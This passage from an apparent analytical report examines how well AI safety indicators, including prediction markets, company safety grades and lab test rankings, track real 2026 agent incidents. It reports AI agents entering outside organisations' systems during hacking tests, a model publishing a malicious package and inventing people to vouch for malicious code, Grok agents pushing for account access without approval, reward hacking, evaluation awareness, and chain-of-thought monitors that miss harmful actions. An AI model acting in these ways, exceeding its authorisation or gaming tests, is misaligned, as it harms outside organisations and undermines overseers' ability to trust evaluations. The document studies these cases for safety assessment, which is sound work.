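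The distortion is worse for unlikely events. Discounting at 5% a year, someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening within ten years values the "no" contract at 0.98 / 1.05¹⁰, or about 60 cents. They will buy it only if "yes" costs more than 40 cents. A price of 35 cents could therefore persist even if every informed trader agreed on 2%. Paying interest on the stakes would largely solve this problem. It doesn't arise on Metaculus, because users there stake no money.

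A bet on human extinction, however, can't be paid out at any interest rate. Let q be the price of a contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct.

| Buyer | If humanity survives | If humanity goes extinct |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", at price q | Loses q | Nobody is left to collect |
| "No", at price 1 − q | Gains q | Nobody is left to pay |

The "yes" contract is worthless to its buyer whether the risk is 1% or 90%. Without discounting, its price should fall to zero. If it stays higher, traders may not want to lock up their money for a small gain, or some people may be buying "yes" to make a point.

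One solution is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if he thinks there is a 50% chance that it will. But the bet is also a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who just wanted cash might accept the same terms, so it would be hard to tell from the prices of such bets, as it is from bond prices, whether people feared catastrophe or wanted money sooner.

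### Thin markets, disputes and interested parties

A specialised safety question may have few traders. If $2,000 is enough to buy every contract on offer between 5 and 15 cents, anyone with that much money can triple the price. Other traders can profit by correcting it, but only if they notice and the contract ends soon enough to make the trade worthwhile.

Disputes about the answer are also likely. The outcome of a contract on whether a Google model would cause a "misalignment incident" in 2026 might have depended on who decided, because Google did not count Gemini's intrusions as misalignment. A better question for 2027 might be "Will an organisation report that another company's AI model entered its systems without a person instructing it to?" People could still disagree about what counts as an instruction, but the developer would no longer decide the answer alone.

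Developers can also influence the outcome. A company could delay disclosing an incident until after a contract expires, or tune a model to win votes on Arena. Its employees might trade on what they know. This would make the price more accurate, but it could give someone a reason to keep a problem secret until they had bought enough contracts.

### What these markets do well

Prediction markets still have advantages over most of the other indicators. A price can change within minutes of an incident, whereas the AI Safety Index takes months. Old prices remain on record, so a platform can't quietly revise them. Forecasts are also numerical, so anyone can score them, unlike Anthropic's "very low" risk rating.

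A common method is the Brier score,

B = (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened scores 0.04, while someone who gave 50% scores 0.25. Averaged over many questions, the scores show who forecasts well.

Scoring forecasters works poorly for rare events. Suppose the true chance of an incident is 2% and two forecasters say 1% and 2%. The better forecaster's average advantage in Brier score is only 0.0001 per question. For that advantage to be twice its standard error, both would need to answer about 3,100 independent questions of this kind. A good record on elections or model launches might be some reason to trust a forecaster on AI catastrophes, but it can't show that they can tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk.

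Short-dated questions about company conduct avoid most of these problems. A contract on whether all six signatories of the White House accord will hold their board meetings by 31 January 2027 would resolve within weeks and cost traders almost nothing in lost interest. The companies control the outcome, which is useful here because the price would measure how far traders trust the promise. If companies usually kept their promises when the price was high and broke them when it was low, outsiders would have a tested way to judge which commitments are credible.

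## The agent incidents of 2026 as a test of the indicators

Until the summer of 2026, outsiders could mostly only check indicators of AI safety against each other. Then several developers disclosed that their AI agents had entered the computer systems of outside organisations. Anyone can now compare earlier grades and test results with what the models did.

### The disclosures

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's internal systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six runs, in which a Claude model gained access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error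 had left the connection open.

In August Meta disclosed an intrusion during a test, and in September Google disclosed three intrusions by Gemini. That month Anthropic (2026) also reported that its first search had missed a fourth incident, from January.

Victims often didn't know. Anthropic initially managed to reach two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had detected the activity.

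### Grades and incidents side by side

The table compares the Future of Life Institute's July grades with agent incidents that became public from July onwards.

| Company | Overall grade | Risk assessment grade | Agent incidents made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Four during its own tests; nine runs in a UK government test |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Hugging Face; one run in the same UK test |
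| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | Three intrusions during tests |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | One intrusion during a test |
| Z.ai | D- | F | Not known |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | Not known |
| xAI | F | D- | 31 blocked attempts to open company accounts |
| DeepSeek | F | F | Not known |
| Mistral | F | F | Not known |

Of the nine companies, the four that disclosed intrusions during tests have the highest grades. There are 126 ways to pick four of the nine, so if grades and disclosures were unrelated, the chance of this match would be less than 1%.

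"Not known" doesn't mean zero. The Index had already recorded an Alibaba agent acting without permission before July, for example.

Outsiders made the xAI incident public. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* reports that the security company NewCore caught two Grok Bot agents trying 31 times in five days to open work email, calendars and other accounts without approval. NewCore's software blocked every attempt. One employee had turned down the bot's offers of recurring tasks four times in an afternoon, and the bot tried again the next morning. xAI said a background check-in feature had caused the attempts, and later let organisations switch the feature off.

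This happened in ordinary use, so it may be more relevant to customers than an accident in a hacking test. Outsiders also found the data leak described in Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*, but it resulted from how the product created links, not from an agent's decision.

### Why the leaders have the incidents

The pattern doesn't show that good grades cause or predict harm. All the intrusions that the four leading companies disclosed happened during tests. The same four companies also have the institute's best grades for risk assessment, a grade that rewards thorough testing. Thorough testing for hacking normally means switching off some safeguards, and only companies that run such tests can have accidents in them.

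They also have some of the most capable models. A weaker agent on the same badly configured machine might not have found the open connection, or might have failed to break into anything.

Some incidents have a common cause. One contractor, Irregular, built the exercises behind all four of Anthropic's incidents, so the incidents are not four independent pieces of evidence about the company. If a contractor works for several developers, one fault could appear in several companies' records.

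One company's disclosure also prompts others. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that Anthropic started its review after OpenAI's disclosure, and that Anthropic encouraged other developers to do the same. A company that ignored this advice would report fewer incidents because it had not looked for them.

The expected number of disclosed incidents is roughly

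I = u × λ × d,

where u is how much a company uses its agents, λ the rate of incidents per unit of use, and d the share of incidents that someone both detects and makes public. In an invented example, company A's agents work for 10 million hours and cause one incident per million hours, and A discloses half of them. Company B's agents work for 1 million hours and cause two incidents per million hours, and the public learns of 5%. A would be expected to disclose five incidents and B 0.1, although B's agents are twice as dangerous per hour.

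Some of the incidents also happened too early to test a prediction. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January and the earliest of the other three in April, so when the reviewers graded the company, its models had already broken into real systems and no one had noticed.

### The missing denominator

Comparing companies would require the number of incidents per unit of comparable use. Anthropic has published enough to calculate its incident rate, but the rate depends on which denominator is used.

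| Records searched | Runs with an intrusion | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,006 hacking-test runs | 6 | 4.3 per 100,000 |
| About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 7 | 1.5 per 100 million |

The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, even though it includes one more run. Neither rate is a good basis for comparison, because the model probably had no opportunity to attack anyone in most of the 481 million transcripts. A fairer denominator would be hours spent on difficult hacking tasks with internet access and no safeguards. No public source appears to give that figure for all nine companies.

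The incident count is uncertain too. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought after the fact, and they would have missed the incident the company considers most worrying, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Because of the model's reasoning, the monitor judged that everything was simulated. A developer that relied on such monitors would record fewer incidents for models that are better at rationalising their actions.

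### Accident or misalignment?

Deciding which incidents count as alignment failures also takes judgment. In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models had apparently believed that their targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the incidents reflected two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning about whether the targets were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

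Anthropic changed its mind after rerunning the models from points within the original transcripts and altering the evidence available to them. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped.

The reruns also undermined the apparent trend of more advanced models behaving better. In July, Anthropic noted that the newest of the three models had stopped when it realised its target was real. In the reruns, that model continued the attack most of the time, so its earlier restraint may have been luck. Someone classifying the incidents in August could have recorded no misalignment and an improving trend, and would have had to withdraw both a month later. Google's judgment that Gemini's intrusions were not misalignment could also change after a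 closer look.

The pre-release audit behind Anthropic's "best aligned" claims failed seriously. Anthropic admits that the audit did not warn it of misalignment this severe, although its system cards had described milder forms. It had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

Comparisons are more informative when every model gets the same task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) produced such a comparison as a by-product of a hacking test, described in its *Incident Report* (2026). It ran a challenge 122 times with seven models and deliberately left internet access open and the developers' cyber safeguards off.

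In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions | Share of runs | 95% range, if runs were independent |
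|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

A split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time if Mythos 5 and Sol were equally likely to misbehave and the runs were independent, but the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. If Mythos 5 received that prompt more often, that would explain part of the difference, though AISI says agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

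The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence because they averaged only nine runs each. A model with Mythos 5's rate would get through nine runs without an unsanctioned action about 12% of the time.

The result does not match the July grades, in which Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI. But each grade covers a whole company, and one company's models can differ enormously. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) describes Anthropic's recreations of the most serious run. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of attempts, compared with 0–13% for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal model. Once an attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own only 2% of the time.

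One earlier indicator, the UK institute's sabotage test, did single out the right model. In the results, reprinted in the July system card for Opus 5, Mythos 5 did far worse than the other four Claude models. Testing specific models under identical conditions therefore gave a better warning than the company's grade, though this is only one success, chosen in hindsight.

The same test was a poor guide to the absolute rate of harmful behavior. Opus 5 almost never continued the sabotage, but in Anthropic's recreation of a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, it took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world.

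Comparable rates are needed because yes-or-no records may not distinguish between models. The UK institute had recently found that every frontier model it tested for cheating cheated, according to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*.

### Do the December rankings agree with the grades?

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December, also puts models from different developers through the same tests. Gray Swan developed 12 of the 17 tests with the chip maker Nvidia, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan says it pays for the public assessments itself and keeps editorial control over the conclusions. The partnership did not guarantee Nvidia good results, since one of its models ranked as the most vulnerable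 to prompt injection.

The ranking by reported reward-hacking rates agrees moderately with the July grades. It puts OpenAI first, followed by Anthropic, xAI and Google. The July order was Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The rank correlation is 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement, but 5 of the 24 possible orders would agree at least this well, so the agreement could easily be chance.

A ranking by resistance to prompt injection would put Google first instead of last. Across 15 attacks, the success rate was 2.3% against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's model.

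Small differences near the top of the reward-hacking ranking mean little because the test has only 25 scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1% could come almost entirely from cheating every time in one scenario, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% from cheating in that scenario one time in five. Grok 4.7's 50.9% must come from at least 13 scenarios.

Astra's rate may also be low partly because the model recognised the test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, as thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

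*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports a ranking closer to the grades, with Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Google, and xAI last. However, the ranking measures how well safeguards stop misuse, not how agents behave.

### How large a proper test would have to be

A proper test of criterion validity would record companies' grades first, then measure how often their agents misbehave under the same conditions, and correlate the two. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of size r at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about

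n = (2.8 / artanh r)² + 3

companies, where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, a standard function on scientific calculators.

| True correlation between grades and behaviour | Companies needed |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 85 |

With nine companies, the test would probably detect a correlation only if it were about 0.8 or higher. That is a lot to expect, since even different ESG agencies' ratings of the same companies correlate less strongly.

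Waiting for more years of data helps less than one might expect, because companies' grades change slowly. If N companies are observed for m years, they provide roughly as much information as

N × m / (1 + (m − 1)k)

independent companies, where k is the year-to-year correlation of the grades multiplied by that of the misbehaviour rates. Suppose these correlations are 0.9 and 0.5, so k is 0.45. Nine companies would then be worth about 16 after five years and could never be worth more than 20. Twenty companies, as many as have signed the Seoul commitments, would be worth about 32 after three years, enough to detect a correlation of 0.5.

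The grading method would also need to stay stable over those three years, and the AI Safety Index's method has not been stable so far. The behavioural test would need scenarios that developers hadn't seen. Anthropic's pre-release tests already include a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution, so a good result on that exercise will be less informative for its future models.
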